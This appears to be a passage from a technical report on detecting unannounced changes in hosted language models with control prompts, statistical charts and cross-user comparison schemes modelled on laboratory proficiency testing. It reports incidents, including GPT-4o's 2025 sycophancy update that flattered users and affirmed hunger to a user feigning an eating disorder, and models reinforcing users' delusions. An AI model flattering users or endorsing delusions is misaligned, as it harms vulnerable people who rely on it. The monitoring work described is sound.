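A more recent comparison is more relevant to unannounced changes. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how OpenAI's models respond to users who drift into delusions or conspiracy theories. A second model played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders marked harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

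Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of a benchmark run in mid-August with the same opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The same comparison for chatgpt-4o-latest showed little change. This is a useful control, because a difference in how the two teams ran the test would probably have affected both models.

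The name is an alias, and OpenAI says it points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Its users therefore knew that the model could change, but they could not tell from the name when it had changed or that it now treated delusional users so differently. Running the 14 conversations monthly would have narrowed down the date of the change.

The study also found that API tests can misrepresent the chat product based on the same model. Human graders gave GPT-4o a harmful-behaviour score of 12.7 per turn through the API and 7.4 in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. A control chart for the API would therefore be an unreliable measure of what ChatGPT's users see, even if OpenAI used identical weights for both.

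Kaplan points out that none of these three studies reports the smallest change it could have detected. This omission matters little for a tenfold reversal, but when a study finds no change, readers cannot tell whether the model was stable or the test was too weak.

### How often endpoints change

The largest continuous record comes from log probability tracking, which sends the letter "x" and compares the probabilities of the first token. Chauvin and colleagues ran it every hour for more than four months in 2025 on 189 endpoints from ten providers, and collected over 1.7 million responses. Some endpoints joined late or left early, so observation totaled 42.8 endpoint-years. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

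| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years observed | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Four others | 3 | 17 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

The 37 observed changes were not quite independent, since two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. If they had been independent, any average rate between about 0.6 and 1.2 changes a year could have produced 37 by chance.

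The alarm rule probably matters more than chance. For each hour, the program compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them and calculated the average change in the tokens' log probabilities. It reported a change only when this figure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. A change of 1.0 in a log probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. Chauvin and colleagues chose such a strict rule because they had no way to check which alarms were real.

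With limits this wide, ordinary noise should rarely cause an alarm, but the monitor was much less sensitive than in the laboratory, where it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It could also miss a gradual change. If a provider updated a tenth of its servers each day for ten days, no two neighbouring windows would differ by much. The true rate for changes of all sizes is therefore probably higher than 0.86 a year.

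Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues consider this notable because users might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. Open-weight models made up most of the monitored endpoints and roughly three-quarters of the observation time, but they also had a higher rate of suspected changes, at about 1.1 per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 for other models. The weights are only one part of the system, and a host can still change the precision, the serving software or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

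The average is also weak evidence about the services most people use. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, and small hosts of open models supplied most of the data. The method works only where a provider reports log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, 23% of reachable endpoints reported them.

Chauvin and colleagues ran a field trial of border inputs, which are prompts on which a model's two most likely next tokens are tied. The method needed only the text of the responses. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026, and counted a change when an endpoint's responses stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this test.

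Eight changes in 23 days would be 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log probability tracking. But with so few changes, the true rate for these endpoints could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7. The two trials also covered different endpoints, and border inputs can respond to much smaller changes than the first trial's strict rule could detect. Together, the trials suggest that an endpoint for an open model typically has a detectable change about once or a few times a year, with large differences between hosts.

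Stability Monitor, which compares 800 short responses at each check, showed the clearest difference between hosts. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used it to watch one version of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. No check of Moonshot's own endpoint triggered an alarm, but nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, did.

DeepInfra probably did not install a new model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that varying load and a mixture of machines can make an endpoint permanently unsteady, which makes it harder to say what counts as a change. Their test adds to the problem because it judges each difference against the scatter of responses within a check and makes no allowance for normal variation between checks. A laboratory that set its limits this way would also reject run after run. The result is good evidence that DeepInfra's endpoint was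 less consistent than Moonshot's, but it cannot be used to count silent changes.

### Few alarms have a known cause

Chauvin and colleagues' two trials produced 45 suspected changes, and a public record explains only one of them. The host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-weight model on 29 January 2026, according to its changelog. Border inputs detected the switch. Two other suspected changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may be related to another changelog entry, for a DeepSeek model's move to a newer version six days earlier. But that entry concerns Together AI's service, so the link to the other two hosts is a guess.

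The confirmed case validates the method, but it does not count as a silent change because Together AI had announced the switch. Customers who did not read the changelog would still not have expected a different model under the old name.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about the changes suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The host Parasail confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that an alarm in December 2025 coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

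In these confirmed cases, Together AI replaced the whole model and Parasail replaced only the machines running it, yet both changes produced the same kind of alarm. A customer who receives such an alarm cannot tell whether to retest everything or do nothing. None of the three monitors measured refusals, honesty or accuracy after an alarm, so nobody knows how many of these changes made the answers worse.

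Better changelogs would let researchers check alarms against them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model providers on what they disclose after release. Eight keep a public changelog, but these mostly record launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes relevant to safety. None lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation. One person did the scoring, though the second author checked the evidence afterwards.

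DeepSeek's changelog lists ten releases in 19 months under the unchanged alias deepseek-chat, or about one every two months. That is several times the average rate in the log probability study. Users who can choose a fixed snapshot instead are therefore likely to avoid many changes, which leaves fewer for monitoring to detect.

Some providers' terms may also discourage outsiders from testing for changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in language that could cover it.

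### OpenAI's changing codes and steady probabilities

The absence of alarms at OpenAI is unlikely to be due to chance. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, its 19 endpoints should have produced about six during 6.9 years of observation, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. Some instability is still possible, because a true rate of 0.4 changes a year would produce no alarms about 6% of the time. GPT-4o also had one suspected change on Microsoft's Azure service, so the same family of models was not equally steady everywhere.

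The system fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected seem to contradict this. In two months, they recorded at least 37 different fingerprints for every model name, though they had fixed the prompt, seed, temperature and account to rule out causes on their own side. They conclude that even a dated snapshot does not refer to one stable configuration.

Both studies include the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for it between March and May 2026, while Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in its log probabilities between June and December 2025. The periods do not overlap, so OpenAI could have started changing the system more often in 2026. A simpler explanation is that most of the codes represent differences between servers or software versions that barely affect the output. If requests were always spread over many such configurations, the probabilities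 would fluctuate around a steady average, and a monitor that compares one day's average with the next would correctly detect no change.

The codes do contain some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot (94% of that snapshot's codes) and none with the May and November 2024 snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August version. A user could have noticed the alias moving to another snapshot because the whole set of codes would have changed, but a single new code would have been very weak evidence of a move.

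Ristea and Mavroudis go further, arguing that so much variation in configuration would defeat monitors that treat a model's outputs as a stand-in for the model. Their data do not support this, because they analysed the codes and not the responses. Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by recording the code and the log probabilities from the same requests, then checking whether the probabilities differ between codes. Customers can ignore the codes if they do not. If the probabilities differ for a few codes, customers on those servers may be getting a different service.

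The evidence of stability also comes from an older generation of models. All three monitors' field results date from 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they don't establish that the newest models are as stable as GPT-4o was.

### Changes that an average conceals

Evidence on more recent models comes from announced upgrades. For *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. The questions covered graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. The repeated answers let them test whether a model had become better or worse at each question. They counted a change as reliable only if the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

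On all three benchmarks, every upgrade made performance reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score on the knowledge questions rose by only 1.4 points, with performance improving on 7.6% of the questions and worsening on 4.4%. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the mathematics average rose by 7.3 points, but performance worsened on 6% of the problems.

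Xu and Wu checked their procedure by shuffling the answers between versions 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, it found no reliable changes. However, they questioned the three models one after another over two weeks, and the check does not rule out differences in serving conditions between those periods, which would count as differences between models. Server load seems unlikely to move so many questions by 20 points in both directions, so most of the changes are probably real.

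They also chose benchmarks on which the models neither always succeeded nor always failed, so the percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary work. But the helpline company also chose borderline questions for its refusal test. An update could make the model refuse many more questions about paracetamol and many fewer about sleeping pills, while leaving the company's chart of the average almost flat. Separate charts for each group of questions would reveal this only if the company had grouped the questions by medicine.

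Formatting again accounted for much of one apparent decline. The instruction-following benchmark has a strict grader and a lenient one that ignores small differences in layout. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the lenient score by 0.04 points. The same thing happened to GPT-4's code in 2023, to a greater degree. Running both graders on the same responses takes almost no extra work, and the gap between the two scores can be charted separately.

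Testing questions individually requires many answers to each one. When Xu and Wu kept only one answer per question from each model, their test could not confirm any of the 457 reliable changes. The helpline company can collect enough answers through its daily checks, without sending each question 50 times in one day. Fifty days of answers before an update and fifty after it would usually be enough to identify a question whose refusal rate had risen from 30% to 70%, even if the average over all 200 questions had stayed within its limits.

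## Published failures and what control prompts would have shown

Providers have published accounts of several faults in their own services. These accounts include the date of a change, its cause and sometimes its size, which outside monitors usually don't know. None of the accounts mentions a customer who was running a control chart at the time, so any estimate of what control prompts would have shown is an inference, usually based on an assumed baseline.

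### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations and got some that celebrated hunger.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blames the sycophancy on several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

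OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. So OpenAI needed about two days after the rollout to recognise the problem and two more to reverse the update.

OpenAI's checks before release had not included a test for sycophancy. The tests it did run had good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

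Accounts differ on whether OpenAI announced the update. Ristea and Mavroudis call the shift towards sycophancy unannounced, and OpenAI admits that it "didn't proactively announce" the update. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on 25 April that GPT-4o had improved in "both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported. OpenAI's release notes for that day also describe "subtle changes" that make the model more proactive. Users could therefore know about the update, but OpenAI did not tell them that the model would flatter them more.

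The April update probably did not affect dated API snapshots. Neowin reported on the day of its release that it was available only in ChatGPT. OpenAI's note on the previous update, in March, says the new version could be used through the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias Willison (2025) describes. The April note mentions no API model. OpenAI's API changelog has no GPT-4o entry for April either, but this is weak evidence because it also omits the March update.

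*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives the April version a dated name and reports that OpenAI went back to the November 2024 snapshot. The November date is probably wrong, because OpenAI says only that it restored the previous version, and it had updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o in both January and March.

A control chart run through the API would therefore probably have shown no change while ChatGPT's users were using a different model. Catching the fault required sending control prompts through ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI was best placed to do. Suitable prompts would describe a bad plan or a false belief, and a grader would record whether the model endorsed it.

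Suppose the model normally endorsed 30% of 200 such prompts, with the same standard deviation of 3.5 points as the helpline company's refusal chart. If the update had raised the rate to 45%, the 1-3s rule would have had a 90% chance of signalling on Saturday, the first full day. If the rate had risen only to 35%, as in the helpline example, the chance would have been 6%. OpenAI has not published the size of the shift. The responses that users complained about suggest it was large, but people share the most extreme examples.

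OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and control prompts sent in fresh sessions would still have missed that effect. A chart of user ratings would also have been misleading, because sycophancy can raise them. The provider would have taken a rise in approval as success unless it had decided beforehand to investigate large changes in either direction.

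Such a chart would have been more useful before the release. Testers had warned OpenAI, but their warning was only an impression, while the favourable results were numerical. A sycophancy test with a limit fixed in advance would probably have made the warning harder to overrule. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

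### Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025

Anthropic's faults were harder to see because they affected only some requests. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September 2025. According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), a separate bug affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. InfoQ (2025) lists a third bug, which affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 in late August.

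Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error started, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Chauvin and colleagues write that the bugs went undetected for weeks "despite affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at peak", which makes the delay look worse than it was. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the error behind this figure affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. The share grew from 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

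About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sends 44 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. This helps explain how complaints could build up while average quality hardly changed.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the fault. The company explains, in a passage Willison quotes, that this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. A customer would not have had the second problem, because it can read every response to its own control prompts. The incident log lists the API among the affected services, so the fault could at least have affected the responses to control prompts sent through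 it.

### How dilution hides a fault

If a fault reaches a share f of requests and moves a behaviour by d on those requests, the control mean moves by only f × d. With n independent answers, each with a standard deviation of s, the mean has a standard deviation of s/√n. The shift in standard deviations is therefore

f × d × √n / s.

Halving f halves the shift, and only four times as many answers will restore it. In general, the number of answers needed grows as 1/f². For the 1-3s rule to have a 90% chance of signalling in one run, the shift must be 4.28 standard deviations: 3 to reach the limit and another 1.28 so that 90% of results fall beyond it. Hence

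n = [4.28s/(fd)]².

Suppose a customer sends Sonnet 4 programming tasks. It normally solves 80% of them, but misrouted requests succeed only 40% of the time. Anthropic has not published how much quality fell, so this drop of d = 40 points is an assumption, and a generous one. The score for a single answer has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 points. The table ignores a slight increase in scatter once the fault begins.

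| Requests affected | Fall in the control mean | Answers needed in one run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 points | 18 |
| 16%, the worst hour | 6.4 points | 720 |
| 0.8%, the early rate | 0.32 points | 286,000 |
| 0.18%, the peak on Amazon's Bedrock service | 0.07 points | 5.7 million |

With 200 tasks a day, the customer would have had a 23% chance of an alarm on a run that coincided with the worst hour. In the first three weeks, its chart would have been almost useless, since even the average of the 24 daily runs from 5 to 28 August would have fallen by only about half of that average's standard deviation. An ordinary chart of the mean would probably have signalled in the last days of August, when Anthropic was already investigating, or not at all.

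Daily serving variation of 2 points, as in the helpline example, would also hide a fall of 0.32 points, no matter how many prompts the customer sent.

Charting the spread of the scores can work much better, because a diluted fault leaves most answers alone and badly damages a few. Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 100, normal answers average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and misrouted answers average 40. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the standard deviation of individual scores rises from 5 to 6.1.

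A 3 SD limit on the mean of 1,000 answers would catch this fault about one time in five. But about eight of the answers would come from the wrong server, and nearly all of those would score below 65. Only one or two normal answers in a thousand score that low. An alarm set off by six or more scores below 65 would catch the fault 90% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate as the 1-3s rule.

Pass-or-fail scores do not offer this advantage when the provider routes each request independently, because their spread depends only on the average. The customer can get a similar effect by choosing tasks that the model almost never fails, so that a few failures are enough to trigger an alarm. The advice for the helpline's refusal questions was the opposite, because prompts the model refuses about half the time are best at revealing a small change that affects every request. The model may also pass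 such easy tasks on a faulty server, especially if it can correct its own mistakes. Copying a long list exactly might be a good choice, since a single wrong token fails the task and the model cannot correct it.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. If a script sent all its prompts in one conversation, the whole run might go to one server. At the peak, the score would then have dropped by the full 40 points in roughly one run in six and looked normal in the others, and the customer might have dismissed the bad run as a glitch. Splitting each run into many separate conversations and comparing their scores would reveal the problem, because the wrong answers would cluster in the affected conversations.

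After these bugs, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These would amount to control prompts run by the provider. Because the provider knows which server handled each request, it can chart each group of servers separately, so that normal results from the other groups don't mask a fault in one.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

A changed system prompt, by contrast, normally applies to every request to the product that uses it. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Citing xAI, they attribute the changes to rogue employees or bad updates.

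Without dilution, a modest set of control prompts could detect such a change if the prompts touched on its subject, but an outsider cannot predict the subject. If somebody adds an instruction about one political controversy, a chart of refusals on medical questions may not change. A user could cover more subjects by asking open questions on many topics and using a grader that flags answers raising a subject the question did not.

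Change detection does not require guessing which subject a change affects. Model equality testing detected most of the system prompts that Wang and colleagues added to models. It would probably have had a similar chance of detecting the change to Grok, though the added prompts served a different purpose.

Control prompts could still miss a bad system prompt for two practical reasons. X's system prompt is part of the X product, so a customer who called Grok through xAI's API might have seen nothing unusual. A provider may also remove a bad prompt within hours. If the prompt stays in place for 12 hours, a single daily check has only a 50% chance of running in that time, however sensitive it is.

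In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A dated record of which borderline but lawful image requests Grok refused might have narrowed down the possible versions, but only if the same safeguard governed those requests and the ones that produced the images.

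### Claude Code in spring 2026

Detecting each of the three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have required a different control. The first came on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained this in a message within the product. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

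The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic intended the change to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April and removed four days later. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

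Users again noticed the problems first. Anthropic began looking into their reports in early March but could not at first tell them from normal variation, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Several weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with the word limits, but a broader set of evaluations during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one test.

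None of the three faults affected the API, so control prompts sent to it would have missed them all. Control prompts sent through Claude Code would probably have missed the memory bug too if each one started a fresh session, as is usually advised. A suitable control would be to start a programming task, wait just over an hour, and then ask several follow-up questions about the choices made before the break, but few people would think of this test before hearing of the bug.

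A chart of the tokens charged for each session might have revealed the bug without such foresight, because the bug also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored input. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Any rise in tokens would have appeared only in sessions with a long break.

The effect of the word limits would have been much easier to detect from response length than from the share of tasks solved. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, and the model normally solves 80% of the tasks, a customer would need about 3,300 tasks in one run for a 90% chance of an alarm. Suppose instead that the customer tracked the length of final responses to 50 control tasks, which averaged 180 words with a standard deviation of 60. A fall to 100 words would move the average by more than nine standard errors on the first day. The alarm would give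 the customer a reason to run the larger test, although it would not show that the code had become worse.

Anthropic added the word limits on the day it released Opus 4.7. Customers who switched immediately had no baseline for the new model, so they could not have separated the prompt's effect from the model's, but customers who stayed with Opus 4.6 could have.

One user did find the decline by measurement. InfoQ (2026) reported that this user audited 6,852 saved session files and found that the tool's behaviour had shifted. The audit used ordinary work, much as a laboratory can chart its patients' results. It therefore covered long and interrupted sessions, but the user's tasks may also have changed over the same weeks.

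### Thinking time, content flags and a faulty start

OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time in January 2026. Its release notes don't include the size of the cut or who noticed it. Users might have been able to detect it by timing responses. If a user timed ten fixed questions a day and the times had a standard deviation of half their mean, a 20% cut would lower the daily average by about 1.3 of its standard deviations. An EWMA chart would detect that shift in roughly a week.

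However, response time is only a rough measure of how much a model reasons. On 3 February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API without changing the model or its weights. A chart of response times would have raised an alarm over this harmless improvement. Counting reasoning tokens avoids this problem where the provider reports them.

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring of OpenAI's traffic had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI was already tracking these flags, whereas it had no such measure for sycophancy in the GPT-4o case six weeks earlier.

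Some faults may begin before anyone can record a baseline. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and eight days later fixed a small bug in how the model processed images. If the bug was there from the start, a customer who began a chart on release day would have recorded the faulty results as normal, and the chart could have signalled only when OpenAI fixed the bug. To notice the bug earlier, the customer would have needed images with known correct answers, or results for the same images from a system without the bug.

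## Comparison schemes between laboratories, and between users of a model

Laboratories compare results with one another to find faults that were already present when they measured their baselines. In an external comparison scheme, also called proficiency testing or external quality assessment (EQA), they measure an organiser's samples without knowing what results to expect, report by a deadline and later receive a score. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) describes a German scheme that sends out two samples six times a year and gives laboratories two and a half weeks to report.

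*External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) traces these schemes back to 1947, when an American programme sent solutions of nine substances to about 60 laboratories. Only about 35% of the results were satisfactory.

### How a laboratory gets its score

Many schemes score each result with

z = (result − assigned value)/allowed standard deviation.

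The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, and the allowed standard deviation is how much scatter the organiser will tolerate. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, a paper on tests for mould toxins, gives the usual limits. A z score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable, and anything in between is questionable. If the assigned value for cholesterol is 200 mg/dL and the allowed standard deviation is 5 mg/dL, a laboratory that reports 216 mg/dL has a z score of 3.2, which is unacceptable.

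The assigned value can come from a reference method, a slower, more accurate way of measuring the substance, or from the average of the participants' results. Organisers can also calculate a separate average for each peer group of laboratories that use similar instruments and reagents. Comparison with a peer group shows whether a laboratory runs its instrument as well as other users do. But if every instrument of that type reads 8% too high, all its users will still get good scores.

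*Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* (eCFR, 2026), part of the US federal regulations, requires American laboratories to take part in a comparison scheme for all but the simplest tests. A laboratory must test the scheme's samples along with its patients' samples, using its usual staff and methods and no extra measurements. It must not discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. If it deliberately sends a sample to another laboratory for analysis, it can lose its certification for at least a year.

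For routine chemistry, eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* (2026) requires at least five samples per event and three events a year. A cholesterol result is acceptable if it is within 10% of the target value. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests* (2026) sets the pass mark at 80%, or four samples out of five, and gives a laboratory that misses the deadline a score of zero.

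A laboratory that fails two events in a row, or two out of three, can face sanctions. The first time, the regulator may order staff training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it cannot show that it is correcting the problem. A laboratory that loses its certification for a test this way must wait at least six months and pass two events in a row before the regulator will consider reinstating it.

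### What laboratory schemes catch and miss

Suppose the analyser that reported 216 mg/dL had read 8% too high since the laboratory bought it. The laboratory's own control chart would have a mean of 216 for that material, so the daily controls would stay within their limits. The comparison scheme can reveal the error because most other laboratories do not share it. Schemes also uncover faults nobody was looking for. Ricós and colleagues mention a Belgian scheme that found poor reagent kits and, in some analysers, corroded dispensers.

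However, a laboratory with this error would usually still reach the American pass mark. If the analyser's results have a standard deviation of 4 mg/dL, as in Barry's example, and all five samples have a target of 200, each result has a 16% chance of exceeding the upper limit of 220. The laboratory would therefore pass about 82% of events. Sten Westgard argues that schemes with serious penalties tend to set lenient limits for this kind of test (Westgard (2025), in *QC / EQA / PT*). Germany's rules, which are also legally binding, allow an even larger cholesterol error of 13%.

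Rounds are also infrequent. With three a year, a fault that begins just after one round can last four months before the next. *Standardization in laboratory medicine*, which reports on a Spanish scheme with one round a year, acknowledges that an annual round may not be enough to guarantee accurate results for the rest of the year.

A laboratory may handle a test sample more carefully than a patient's. To discourage this, American rules require the analyst and the laboratory director to sign a statement that they handled the test samples in the routine way. An international protocol by Thompson et al. (2006) has a section on collusion and falsified results.

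The test material can also give misleading results, because it may not behave like patients' blood. In a Dutch scheme covering six enzymes, the coefficient of variation between laboratories was 4.6% to 10.8% with the regular material, but only 2.2% to 4.9% with material that behaved more like patients' samples. So about half of the apparent disagreement came from the regular material. In the German scheme, the organiser had to discard one batch because one type of creatinine test gave very inaccurate results for it on every manufacturer's instruments.

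A scheme can rarely force a manufacturer to fix a test, even after proving that the test is poor. Sten Westgard discusses British cases in which errors lasted for months after the scheme identified them. The laboratories failed, while a manufacturer in that position might get only a letter of concern. Differences between manufacturers' tests for the hormone cortisol have been public since 1991, and *Use of EQA for assessing variation in post-analytical interpretation of results* still found them in 2026.

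### A scheme for users of a model

Customers of a hosted model could run a similar scheme. The main difference from a laboratory scheme is that it would test the provider rather than the participants. Participants would have little reason to cheat, but the organiser would have to keep the prompts secret from the provider until the round began.

Suppose 20 companies and universities use the same open-weight model, five through each of four hosts. On Monday, the organiser gives them the same 200 borderline questions, similar to the helpline company's. Each participant sends every question once during the week, from its own account and region and at varied times of day. It returns the complete requests and responses by Sunday. The organiser scores all the responses with one grader, because a participant using a stricter grader would seem to have a model that refuses more often.

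The median refusal rate is 31%, and the robust standard deviation is 3 percentage points. "Robust" means that a few extreme results barely affect the figure. A simple way to calculate it is to take each result's distance from the median, find the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.48. One participant has a refusal rate of 42%, so its z score is

(42 − 31)/3 = 3.7.

An ordinary mean and standard deviation would have made this result look less serious. If the other 19 results have a mean of 31% and a standard deviation of 3 points, including the 42% result raises the mean to 31.6% and the standard deviation to 3.8 points. The z score would then be 2.7, which counts only as questionable.

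With 20 participants, chance would produce at least one score as extreme as 3.7 in about one round in 200, but at least one score beyond 2 in about 60% of rounds. The organiser should therefore ask participants with questionable scores to repeat the test before anyone looks for a cause.

Sampling alone is enough to explain the scatter among the other participants. When a participant sends 200 questions like the helpline company's, it produces a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. The 42% needs another explanation, and the other participants' results help to narrow down the possibilities. The table shows typical refusal rates for three possible patterns.

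| Pattern | Host A | Host B | Host C | Host D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant deviates | 31%, but 42% for one participant | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| One host deviates | 36% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Everyone moves together | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

**One participant deviates.** If the other four customers of host A have ordinary results, the host has probably not changed the model for everyone. The participant's own software may be adding something to the questions, or the host may be testing a new configuration on some accounts. To find out which, the participant and one of the other customers can exchange their saved requests and send them again. If the other customer now gets the high refusal rate, the participant's software is the likely cause. If the participant still gets it, the host is probably treating that account differently. An 11-point difference between their refusal rates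 would be 2.7 standard errors if each sent the 200 requests once, and 3.8 if each sent them twice.

**One host deviates.** When all five customers of host A average 36%, most of their individual z scores are below 2, so no single result is alarming. The organiser has to compare the hosts as groups. The difference between five participants and the other 15 has a standard error of

3 × √(1/5 + 1/15) = 1.5 points,

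so a gap of 5 points is 3.2 standard errors. This assumes that the participants' results are independent. If each host's refusal rate also varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 2 points, affecting all of its customers, the standard error rises to 2.8 points and the gap could easily be chance. The organiser would then need more rounds to see whether the difference lasts.

Scores calculated only within peer groups would hide this fault, because host A's customers all agree with one another. The organiser should therefore report two scores for each participant, one comparing it with all participants and one comparing it only with customers of the same host.

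If a change affects all 20 participants equally, the median moves with them and every z score stays near zero. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the responses did not mention it. Comparing customers with one another in the same week could not have revealed it.

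The organiser can detect such changes by charting the median from round to round. *Interlaboratory Comparison as a Source of Information for the Product Evaluation Process*, which compares laboratories that test tile adhesives, gives the uncertainty of an average based on participants' results as 1.25 × SD/√n. For 20 participants and a standard deviation of 3 points, the uncertainty is 0.84 points. The difference between two rounds then has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a rise from 31% to 36% would be clear. The organiser should also regrade some old responses, in case the grader has changed rather than the model.

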